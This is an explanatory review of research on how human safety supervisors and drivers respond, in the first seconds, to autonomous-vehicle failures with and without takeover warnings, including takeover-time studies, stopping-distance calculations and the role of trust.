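# How human safety supervisors perform in the first seconds after an unexpected autonomous-vehicle failure

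## What does a safety supervisor do, and how long is there to act?

A safety supervisor continuously watches an automated vehicle and must intervene when needed, even if the vehicle gives no sign of trouble. Companies and regulators also call this person a safety driver, test operator or safety monitor. Typically the supervisor sits in the driver's seat of a car that is still under development, while software steers, accelerates and brakes on a public road. For most of a shift, the supervisor doesn't need to intervene. When the software makes a mistake, the supervisor may have only a second or two to notice and correct it.

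The California DMV, which licenses autonomous-vehicle testing in the state, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the vehicle and its automated driving system, and can take over. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists three things the test driver must monitor: events around the vehicle, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the automated system reacts to its surroundings. Any driver monitors the first two, but a test driver must also judge the system's driving as it happens.

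### The supervisor among other roles

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* (2026), Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, lists six jobs that people do around automated vehicles. Each can be done on site or over a data link. An operator runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering. A supervisor controls nothing until an intervention is needed, and has to notice that need without help. A decider answers a question that the vehicle sends, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. A responder deals with an incident that has already happened, such as a crash or a stuck vehicle, and often has to improvise. Standby staff wait for one of these assignments, and maintainers charge, clean and repair the vehicles.

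A supervisor has to notice the problem, while a remote adviser hears of it only after the automation has detected its own difficulty, and so need not watch continuously. The robotaxi industry argues from this that remote advisers carry no responsibility for safety. Koopman disagrees, because a wrong answer about a traffic light can cause a crash. A vehicle that has stopped and sent a query can wait for the adviser's reply, but a supervisor may have to act before the vehicle hits something. One person may also do several of these jobs within seconds. A supervisor who turns the wheel becomes an operator, and then a responder if the car still hits something.

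SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the software controls both speed and steering while a driver supervises. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, describes that driver as ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set limits and must request a takeover when it needs one. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within its limits, so a finished vehicle has no supervisor, but a vehicle still being tested usually has one.

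Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 4 test car with a safety driver is hard to tell from a Level 2 car with an owner at the wheel. In both, a person watches the automation and is supposed to step in. Because of this similarity, experiments on ordinary drivers, which make up most of the evidence, are relevant to professional supervisors. The two groups still differ, since a developer can select, train and monitor its supervisors, and can also keep them at the task for a whole working day. An SAE level specifies the role that the design assigns to a person, not how well the person performs it, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has that role.

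### Warnings, silent failures and surprises

An automated vehicle can issue a takeover request, a signal telling the person to take control, only if it recognises that it is near a limit. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes silent failures, in which the vehicle behaves wrongly without giving an explicit alert. These happen because the fault that impairs the driving can also impair the system's monitoring of itself. In one of the paper's examples, the software loses track of a lane boundary and starts following some other marking on the road.

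*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 48 licensed drivers, traces silent failures to two stages of the software. The perception stage may miss a pedestrian altogether, or the planning stage may choose a path that conflicts with the hazard. In both cases the automation keeps controlling the car, so the supervisor sees a vehicle driving normally towards something it should avoid.

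A warning may not leave the supervisor enough time to act. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, drove two Level 2 cars through bends on a closed test track at up to 120 km/h. When the cars drifted out of lane, their lane-departure warnings came only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds beforehand, and the lane-keeping functions switched off at the same moment. Two young, experienced drivers supervised these runs, but the warning times depend on the cars and would be as short for any other driver.

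Whether the supervisor expects the failure matters as much as whether a warning sounds. Koopman distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the supervisor understands and can manage comfortably. For example, if a system does not try to detect traffic lights, the supervisor learns to handle every light. A misbehaviour is something like a sudden swerve, a burst of acceleration or hard braking for no reason. Koopman regards misbehaviours that an ordinary supervisor cannot counter as design defects, and adds that even professional drivers will struggle with the most abrupt ones.

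In practice, the boundary is less clear. A system may need visible lane markings, but nobody can say exactly how worn the paint must be before the markings no longer count as visible. A car that stops for almost every red light is arguably more dangerous than one that stops for none. Neither car warns the supervisor when it fails, and the supervisor cannot predict which light the first one will miss.

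Testing also changes which failures remain. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, observe that supervisors report the hazardous behaviour they detect easily and developers then correct it. The remaining hazardous behaviour tends to be the hardest for people to detect and deal with. A supervisor's record with earlier software may therefore overstate how well they will handle failures in a newer version.

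### From the first sign to the car's response

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle that its software has not detected. A sign of the failure has to appear, and the supervisor has to see it, recognise it as a failure, choose an action and move a hand or foot. Then the vehicle has to respond. Each step takes time, and the intervention can fail at any of them.

When the sign appears is open to argument. Wang and colleagues distinguish hazards in plain view from hidden ones that the driver must infer from context. In one of their scenarios, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car that is visible from about 70 metres. A vehicle travelling at 40 mph covers that distance in 3.9 seconds. A supervisor who treats the parked car as a clue has most of that time to prepare, while one who reacts only to the pedestrian has much less.

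Seeing and recognising are parts of situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's definition, which is widely used in human-factors research, this means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor has to do all three for the automation as well as the traffic. Drivers who see an obstacle know whether they are about to brake, but a supervisor has to guess whether the software is, because a car that has not yet slowed down may be failing or may just brake late. Supervisors often have to wait to recognise a failure, which leaves them less time to act.

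The supervisor chooses whether to brake, steer, do both or do neither, and then moves. Reaching the brake pedal takes longer if the foot is on the floor than if it hovers over the pedal. Finally, the brakes build up pressure and the tyres change the car's path. A supervisor in a passenger seat or at a remote desk uses different controls, and the remote supervisor's data link adds further delay.

Response time runs from the first noticeable sign, or from the warning, to the start of the person's action. Researchers disagree on what counts as the start of the action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that some studies measure until the hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, commonly a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel.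 Under the hands-on-wheel measure, a supervisor whose hands never left the wheel would have a response time of zero, even if they had not yet understood what was happening.

Measured reaction time also depends on which event starts the clock, as a crash that Li and colleagues reconstructed shows. In October 2022, a Level 2 car entered a motorway exit ramp in China at 111 km/h without slowing. Its automated steering switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before impact. The car left its lane 1.75 seconds before impact, the driver braked and steered with 0.75 seconds left, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. The driver therefore acted 1.65 seconds after the loss of steering control, but only 1.0 second after the lane departure, which was easier to see.

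### How much time the physics leaves

The time budget is the time between the first moment a failure could be noticed and the last moment action can still prevent harm. Work on takeover requests often uses the same term for a longer interval. For example, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) counts the whole time to collision from when the request is issued, including the seconds when the car is already braking or too close to stop. For a supervisor, the relevant end point is closer to what *The Safety Shell* (2023) calls the last safe intervention time, which is how long the vehicle can stay on its present course before an emergency manoeuvre has to begin.

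Example (a): an obstacle ahead. A car travels at 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, towards a stationary obstacle 3 seconds away. The distance available is 17.9 × 3, about 54 metres. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car at about 7 m/s². If the supervisor takes *t* seconds to respond, the car needs

distance to stop = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. The braking part comes to 17.9² ÷ 14, or about 23 metres, however quick the person is. A response time of 1.5 seconds adds 27 metres, and the car stops in about 50 of the 54 metres. A response time of 2.5 seconds adds 45 metres, which leaves 9 metres for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 31 mph.

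| Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Stops 13 m short |
| 1.5 s | Stops 4 m short |
| 1.7 s | Stops almost touching |
| 2.0 s | Hits at 19 mph |
| 2.5 s | Hits at 31 mph |
| 3.0 s | Hits at 40 mph, without braking |

The supervisor therefore has about 1.7 seconds to start braking, although the obstacle is 3 seconds away. This calculation assumes a level road and brakes that reach full force at once. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, which leaves slightly less time. The time also shrinks as speed rises, and at 70 mph an obstacle 3 seconds ahead leaves less than 0.8 seconds to start braking. Steering can remain possible for longer, because moving a car 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the car needs an empty space to move into.

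With the same numbers, a supervisor who waits to see what the software will do loses most of the time available to act. If the software normally brakes for obstacles at a firm 5 m/s², it would start 32 metres from the obstacle, 1.2 seconds after the 3-second mark. A supervisor who waits until then has only half a second left to recognise the failure and start braking.

Example (b): a steering fault. A car is driving straight along the middle of its lane when a fault steers it to one side with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². That is no violent swerve. It is what the occupants would feel in a bend of 160 metres radius at 40 mph. The lane on Li and colleagues' track was 3.6 metres wide and their cars 1.79 and 1.90 metres, which left 0.85 to 0.9 metres on each side. From a standing start sideways, the time to cover a distance *d* is

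*t* = √(2*d*/*a*)

and with *d* at 0.9 metres and *a* at 2 m/s² it comes to about 0.95 seconds.

Even 0.95 seconds overstates the time available, because by then the car is crossing the line at 1.9 m/s sideways and turning the wheel cannot keep it in the lane. If the supervisor's correction pushes the car back as hard as the fault pushed it out, it must take effect within about 0.67 seconds. Mole and colleagues, summarising laboratory studies, put responses to obvious and fairly critical silent steering failures at roughly 1 to 2 seconds. Most drivers who respond in that time would stop the car in example (a), but all of them would leave the lane in example (b). Whether they then hit anything depends on what is in the next lane.

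### Why speed and correctness need separate measurements

Whether a driver responds fast enough depends on how much time is available. Mole and colleagues therefore measured how much time remained, when the driver took over, before the car would leave its lane. They simulated faults of varying severity. With one fault, the car would have taken 4.7 seconds to drift off the road, so a driver who needed 2 seconds to take over still had 2.7 seconds left. In example (b), 2 seconds would be more than twice the time available.

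Knowing how much time a supervisor had does not tell us how they used it. A supervisor can make an error of omission, by failing to act or acting too late to help, or an error of commission, by taking a wrong action such as pressing the wrong pedal or swerving into another vehicle. Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets tend to produce short takeover times and poor performance, partly because drivers overreact. Their review covers drivers who received a takeover request, few of them trained supervisors, but takeover time alone does not show how well anyone responded. Koopman expects supervisors to lose both speed and accuracy when a feature they have come to rely on fails.

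In example (a), suppose one supervisor presses the accelerator by mistake after 1.0 second and another presses the brake after 1.5 seconds. A test that records only the first pedal movement ranks the first supervisor higher, even though only the second stops the car. Scoring by collisions alone ignores response time, so a slow supervisor can score well because the lane happens to be empty. It also gives full marks to a supervisor who responds quickly but brakes hard at every shadow, as long as no car is following closely enough to hit them.

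## How quickly do people take over when the car warns them?

Responding to a car's takeover request is easier than supervising because the person doesn't have to work out that something is wrong. Researchers have also studied this task the most, usually with ordinary drivers in a simulator who are reading or watching a video when the request comes. Their response time, called takeover time, averages between two and three seconds. Some drivers take far longer, and a driver who has responded may still not be in control of the car.

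Liang and colleagues reviewed work published since 2010 and found no response time that researchers accept for every situation. Across the 28 conditions they list from three experiments, mean response times ranged from 1.88 to 4.33 seconds. The fastest group was watching a video when an urgent warning came as both a visual signal and a vibration. The slowest were older drivers who were reading and faced no immediate danger.

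Liang and colleagues take their overall average from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean response times in those studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had no need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

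### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, so that only one thing changed at a time.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean response time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
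| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Mean takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since a driver in no hurry checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. A slow response in a relaxed experiment therefore doesn't show that the driver was unable to act sooner, and drivers who respond quickly in an urgent one may have skipped the mirrors.

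Practice makes the overall average takeover time misleadingly short. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded responses came from drivers who had just practiced. A driver who meets a rare failure on the road is more like a driver on the first trial, when responses were about a second slower.

### Why an average hides the slow responders

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured takeover times without time pressure. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph on a simulated motorway with no hazard approaching. They monitored the automation on one drive and read a newspaper on another. From time to time they received a spoken and visual request to resume control, and they could wait until they felt it was safe. Drivers took longer to respond when they were reading, and their response times varied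 more.

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) report that simulator drivers with nothing else to do took between 1.97 and 25.75 seconds to take over, with a median of 4.56 seconds. The middle half of the responses fell within a band 1.63 seconds wide, so most drivers were fairly alike and a few were very slow. At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.75 seconds. The drivers had no reason to hurry, however, so the slowest times don't show that anyone needed that long. In the University of Southampton's *We're making driverless cars safer* (2017), Stanton urges manufacturers to design for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

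A rough calculation shows how much this matters in an emergency. Response times have a long tail on the slow side, which pulls the mean above the median. In 14 studies that gave both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. Suppose the times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Then

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the spread of the logarithms, here about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, half of all drivers respond within 2.4 seconds and 95% within 5.4 seconds, but one in a hundred takes longer than 7.4 seconds.

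Suppose the car warns these drivers 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle at 120 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², as in example (a), it needs 79 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 4.6 seconds. The average driver starts almost 2 seconds before that deadline, but about 9% start too late to stop in time. Some of those could still steer round the obstacle.

Very slow responses may be more common than this curve implies. Under the curve, a response as far above the median as Eriksson and Stanton's slowest would occur about once in 6,000 takeovers, but they recorded one among 26 drivers. Zhang and colleagues also note that the reported means exclude people who never reacted, since they had no response time to record. Those people and drivers who have fallen asleep are the most likely to crash.

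Eriksson and colleagues repeated the exercise on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. The median response time fell to 3.08 seconds and the slowest to 15.41 seconds. The real road is not the only possible reason for the improvement. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen, while the Tesla drivers could simply brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance, and a safety driver sat beside them. The researchers report a strong correlation between simulator and road times, but they sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before comparing them. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it doesn't show that an individual driver would respond similarly in both.

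### From touching the controls to regaining control

Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, timed two stages of a takeover. Thirty participants in a simulator watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h. When they heard the takeover request, they had to press a button to switch to manual mode and then drive. On average, they took 3.12 seconds to press the button and another 3.89 seconds to make their first deliberate steering or pedal input. During this second stage, which lasted 21.20 seconds in the slowest case, the car was in manual mode but the driver had given it no substantial input.

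Urgency shortened the second stage but hardly changed the time to press the button. The second stage took 5.29 seconds when the car ahead kept its speed and 2.73 seconds when that car braked at 4 m/s². A test that timed only the button press would have missed this difference, which matters for safety because Peng and colleagues found that a shorter second stage was associated with a lower risk of coming close to a collision.

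Steadying the car takes even longer. In the simulator study *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014) switched the automation off either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, although they had received no advance request to take over.

Drivers can also respond promptly without knowing what they did. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019) describes a simulator study of 40 people whose automation failed at 55 or 65 mph, triggering a sound and a visual warning. Half of them reported not seeing the visual warning. After taking over, more than three-quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking, and a third of those, roughly ten people, believed that they had braked.

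Accelerating isn't always a mistake. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, most drivers accelerated when the car ahead kept its speed, and most braked when it slowed down. The Mineta researchers measured response times and drift from the centre of the lane, so we can't tell from their results how many of the drivers who accelerated would have hit something. The false memories are more worrying, because a driver who believes they are already braking has no reason to change pedals. Drivers drifted less at 55 mph than at 65 mph, so the researchers suggested lower speed limits for automated cars that rely on a human backup.

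Informed control requires knowing what is around the car. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulator. Drivers had been reading for about six minutes in a car travelling at 110 km/h when the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 8 seconds away. The takeover request came at that moment. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane. The first was initially visible in the mirror, but after 3 seconds it was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could stop, slow down to change lanes behind both cars, or move into the gap between them.

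Fifty of the 113 drivers in the analysis collided with something, mostly with the first of the fast cars. Schnebelen and colleagues had excluded five other people for technical problems or improper takeovers, which included not responding at all. After the drive, the researchers asked everyone to mark on a diagram the vehicles they had seen and how fast each was going. Those who had crashed scored modestly lower on this measure of situation awareness. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes. The researchers had chosen a scenario that they knew about half of drivers would fail, so the 44% crash rate can't be generalized to other takeovers. But it does show that 8 seconds, far longer than the average response time, can be too short for a driver who has to check the next lane.

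Researchers recommend warnings much longer than the average response time to allow for these later stages. Liang and colleagues compared the two in ten experiments and found that the mean response took 2.65 seconds, while the recommended warning left another 6.00 seconds for the rest of the manoeuvre. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so a still longer warning isn't always better.

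### What happened with warnings in real cars

Production cars can give much less notice. In Li and colleagues' track tests, three of the four lane-departure warnings came less than half a second before the car crossed the line. The fastest of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so even a driver that quick would have begun to act only after the car had left its lane. In the tightest bend at 120 km/h, the test drivers let both cars run wide because the track was safe. The bend tests therefore show how late the warnings came but don't show how people would respond to them.

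Li and colleagues also drove the two cars towards stationary obstacles, including a parked car, a pedestrian dummy and a cardboard box. Neither car issued a takeover request, so the researchers treated ordinary warnings as requests. In nine of the 16 combinations of car and obstacle, the car failed to recognise the obstacle and gave no warning. In three it stopped by itself. In the remaining four it gave a warning but didn't stop in time, and the driver took control 0.48 to 1.83 seconds after the warning. Both drivers had been fully briefed and were watching the road.

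Li and colleagues conclude from these tests that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over by steering and 4.12 seconds by braking. Both figures are sums, not measured human limits. Each starts with 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when drivers took over in the nine tests without a warning. That number largely reflects the test rules, which required drivers to wait until a collision was 2 seconds away or less. For steering, the researchers added 0.47 seconds, which is the length of one of the lane-departure warnings, not a driver's response time. For braking, they added the 2.72-second average from Zhang and colleagues, but a minimum based on an average is too short for slower drivers.

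### How far the results apply to trained supervisors

Trained supervisors seem to be quicker on average. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google figure of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, based on 272 automation failures on public roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take the gap between this and the 2.72-second average as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. But test cars normally carry trained drivers who are watching the road, while many simulator participants are ordinary drivers watching a video, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the simulator from the effects of training and attention. The manufacturers' averages also don't show the slowest responses.

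Among ordinary drivers, Level 2 drivers are the closest match to safety supervisors. In Zhang and colleagues' data, mean takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at higher levels. The effects of conditions probably transfer to supervisors better than the times themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that a simulator can get the times wrong and still correctly show what makes people slower. A supervisor holding a phone should therefore also respond late, though the exact delay is unknown.

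The experiments' short drives and long warnings limit what they can show about a supervisor's working day. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) calculated in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that the average participant drove for 51 minutes, including practice, and that half the studies took 36 minutes or less. That leaves little time to become tired or bored. De Winter and colleagues also question the usual 7-second warning. At 120 km/h, the car would have to detect the obstacle from 233 metres away, and they ask why a car that can do this would not simply brake.

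The larger difference is that study participants were usually asked to take over. They received a request for 93% of the response times that Zhang and colleagues collected. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements in test cars on American roads, where the human started three-quarters of the disengagements, usually with no signal to respond to.

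## What happens when the car fails without a warning?

Experiments on failures without a warning have produced very different error rates. In one simulator study, where every 15-second trial contained a steering fault, the car left the road in about one in 400 trials. In a test-track study, 28% of drivers hit an object in their lane after half an hour of almost faultless automation, although nearly all of them were looking at the road. This difference seems to depend more on what the drivers expected than on how much time they had to react. Both studies tested ordinary drivers, not trained safety supervisors.

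### Steering faults of different severity

Mole and colleagues recruited 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, 17 of whom had a UK driving licence. They excluded one person from the analysis because that person repeatedly moved the wheel while the automation was driving. Participants sat in a fixed simulator with their hands resting loosely on the wheel while the car drove itself round a bend at 18 mph. A few seconds into each trial, the software began to steer slightly too much or too little. Of the 28 versions of this fault, the worst would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds if the driver did nothing, and the mildest in 19.5 seconds. The researchers told participants to keep the car within the road edges. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

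Each driver went through 192 trials. In half of them, the driver also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button at each target letter and kept count. This memory task added mental load without drawing the driver's eyes from the road.

The car left the road nine times, or in 0.25% of trials. Each time, the driver had taken over before the car reached the edge but didn't turn it in time.

Drivers responded sooner to more severe faults, but they still had less time left when they took over. For drivers without the memory task, the average result was

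time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F*

where *F* is the number of seconds the fault would take to carry the car off the road. With the worst fault, the average driver took over after 1.1 seconds and had 1.1 seconds left. With a fault that took 4.7 seconds, the average driver waited 2.7 seconds and had 2.0 seconds left. Drivers therefore used up almost two-thirds of any extra time before they acted.

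The memory task made drivers correct later, with about 0.1 seconds less time left, and probably made their responses more variable. Drivers doing the task also turned the wheel about 12% less than other drivers with the same time left.

Differences between the same person's responses from one trial to the next accounted for 61% of the variation in timing, and differences between people for about 35%. If the same holds for supervisors, a company that hires only quick people will still get some slow responses. The sample was small, however, and Mole and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as approximate.

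Nine road exits are too few to show how the risk changes with the severity of the fault. The researchers therefore used their statistical model to simulate a larger population of drivers, and counted a takeover as a failure if the driver had less than half a second left. For a fault that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, 1.3% of simulated takeovers failed without the memory task and 4.4% failed with it. For faults that would take more than 4 seconds to do so, the rates were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

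Mole and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds for real roads. Their drivers had practised, knew that faults were coming and had no traffic to watch. However, the simulator had no vehicle sounds or motion, either of which might have helped drivers notice a fault sooner.

To estimate the effect of surprise, the researchers then added 1 second to every response time, about the delay Zhang and colleagues found for first takeovers. They applied the delay to two cases in which a car stops turning partway round a bend. The car would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds on a rural road at 60 mph, and in 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph. With the added delay, the car left its lane in more than 75% of these failures.

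In the motorway case, the formula above gives the average driver 1.3 seconds left at takeover. Another second of delay reduces this to 0.3 seconds, less than the half-second needed to turn the car. The 75% figure is a projection from the model, and no group of drivers in the experiment failed at close to that rate.

### Hitting an object in plain view

In a more realistic test of surprise, Victor and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a car that performed almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later used the video to time each driver's actions in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

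The 76 drivers were Volvo employees who were neither test drivers nor developers of automated driving. On a test track near Gothenburg, they sat at the wheel of a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h, with a safety driver in the back seat. After half an hour, the car ahead suddenly swerved around a stationary object, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could first see the object from the top of a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car ahead then blocked the view until about 3 seconds before impact.

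The drivers knew this could happen. Sixteen of them had read a manual that described the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, which included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. Half of the trained group had to keep their hands on the wheel. All 76 received reminders if they looked away from the road for too long.

Pipkorn and colleagues call this event a declared limitation of the system and reserve "silent failure" for a system that isn't working as intended. The distinction makes little difference to the driver, because in both cases the car gives no warning and the driver has to realise that it won't act.

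Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object.

| Preparation | Garbage bag | Inflatable car |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, hands free | 5 of 16 crashed | Not tested |
| Training, hands free | 4 of 15 crashed | 3 of 15 crashed |
| Training, hands on the wheel | 4 of 15 crashed | 5 of 15 crashed |

The differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't. The two groups also began steering at similar times, typically 1.3 and 1.6 seconds before reaching the object. With so few drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from holding the wheel.

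Holding the wheel may be more useful when the car makes a sudden steering error, as in example (b). Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who is already holding it may resist the error by reflex. They also cite an experiment in which cars drifted out of their lanes. More drivers intervened successfully when the car required hands on the wheel from anyone who ignored its reminders to look at the road.

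All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds, so looking away at the last moment doesn't explain the crashes. Of those who crashed, about a third never had a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Everyone who avoided the object was steering at least a second before reaching it.

The drivers' expectations better explain the crashes. After the drive, they rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. The 26 with low trust typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for those with high trust, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Almost all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

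The drivers gave these ratings after the event, and people who have just hit something may overstate how much they had trusted the car, because this helps to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report that trust and crashing were associated, but do not claim that one caused the other.

Some drivers may not have taken in what they were looking at. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of a decade of eye-tracking research, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) point out that people often miss things in plain sight. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't perceived the object before the car ahead swerved, although they had been looking towards it, so they effectively had about 3 seconds to react rather than 11. But others had noticed the object and were waiting for the car to deal with it.

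Drivers typically showed the first visible sign of surprise earlier for the larger object, 8.5 seconds before reaching the inflatable car compared with 6.5 seconds before reaching the bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier. The car ahead hid the object for several seconds, so a driver who had noticed it still had to remember it and decide whether the automation would respond. Among the trained drivers, 29 of 30 steered at some point to avoid the inflatable car, and 25 of 30 steered to avoid the bag.

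For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car also drifted slowly into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them never steered it back, and it returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. The lane was empty, so some may have seen no need to intervene. The drift should have shown the drivers that the car could make mistakes, but five of the 16 still hit the bag a quarter of an hour later.

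In a preliminary round, 30 other drivers received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. In that round the car braked by itself 2 seconds before it would have hit the inflatable car, and only one driver had begun to steer by then. The reminders in the later rounds eliminated such long glances away in the group that read the manual, but 31% of that group still crashed.

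The setting limits what these results can show about real traffic, because the drivers knew they were in a study and some thought hitting the object probably wouldn't be dangerous. No group drove through the same event manually, so we don't know how many people would have crashed without automation. The object was avoidable, though, as 55 drivers avoided it.

### When does the clock start?

Suppose a driver on this track began steering 1.5 seconds before reaching the object. The response time would be 9.5 seconds if measured from the first view at the crest, but 1.5 seconds if measured from the moment the object reappeared. Pipkorn and colleagues avoided choosing between these starting points by counting backwards from the collision. This works for comparing drivers in one event, but it doesn't produce a response time comparable with those from other experiments.

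When a car issues a takeover request, researchers measure the driver's response time from the sound or light. Without a request, a dangerous situation may develop gradually, with no obvious beginning. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues propose measuring from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. In one of their examples, a driver on a main road may have been watching a car approach on a side road for some time without concern, because it should give way. Response time is measured from the point when that car is still travelling too fast to stop comfortably.

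The evidence then grows stronger until the danger is beyond doubt. The researchers call the interval between these two points the ramp-up time. To measure it, analysts marked both points by hand in recordings of 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, taken from an American study of people's everyday driving. They used only cases in which the driver was unimpaired and looking ahead. The average relationship was

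response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

with both times in seconds. If the car ahead brakes so hard that the danger is clear within half a second, the formula gives a response time of about 0.9 seconds. If the danger takes 3 seconds to become clear, the response takes about 2.0 seconds. An attentive driver therefore has no single response time that applies to every situation.

The same idea helps explain why experiments disagree. Engström and colleagues compared four simulator studies of drivers following a car that braked. Average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and were shorter when the cars were close together and the one ahead braked hard. But the formula leaves much of the variation between individual drivers unexplained. The analysts also had to judge what each driver would have found surprising, and the researchers call their exact criterion for the second point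 somewhat arbitrary.

For a safety supervisor, this way of setting the clock has an odd consequence. Take example (a) again, in which a car travelling at 40 mph is 3 seconds from a stationary obstacle. Assume that the obstacle is 1.8 metres wide and that a person driving manually finds it surprising straight away. Engström and colleagues treat the danger as clear once the obstacle's image is expanding at 0.05 radians per second. For an obstacle of width *w*, a car travelling at speed *v* reaches this point at a distance of roughly

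*d* = √(*wv*/0.05)

which is 25 metres here. The car gets there after 1.6 seconds. The formula then predicts a response time of 1.4 seconds, which is soon enough to stop.

Suppose a supervisor expects the software to brake 32 metres from the obstacle. The surprise begins when the car passes that point without slowing, 1.2 seconds later than in the manual case. The danger becomes clear after another 0.4 seconds, and the formula gives a response time of 0.8 seconds. Measured from the start of the surprise, the supervisor responds faster than the manual driver, but begins braking 2.0 seconds after the 3-second mark and hits the obstacle at 19 mph.

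This calculation only illustrates the problem, because the formula comes from people driving manually. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment that provides some direct evidence for the effect. In it, adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, failed without warning when that car braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the system to slow down for them.

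Researchers have also built computer models of how surprise leads to action. The models in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) cover events outside the car, such as another road user behaving unexpectedly. Applying them to a supervisor would also require modeling what that person expects from their own car.

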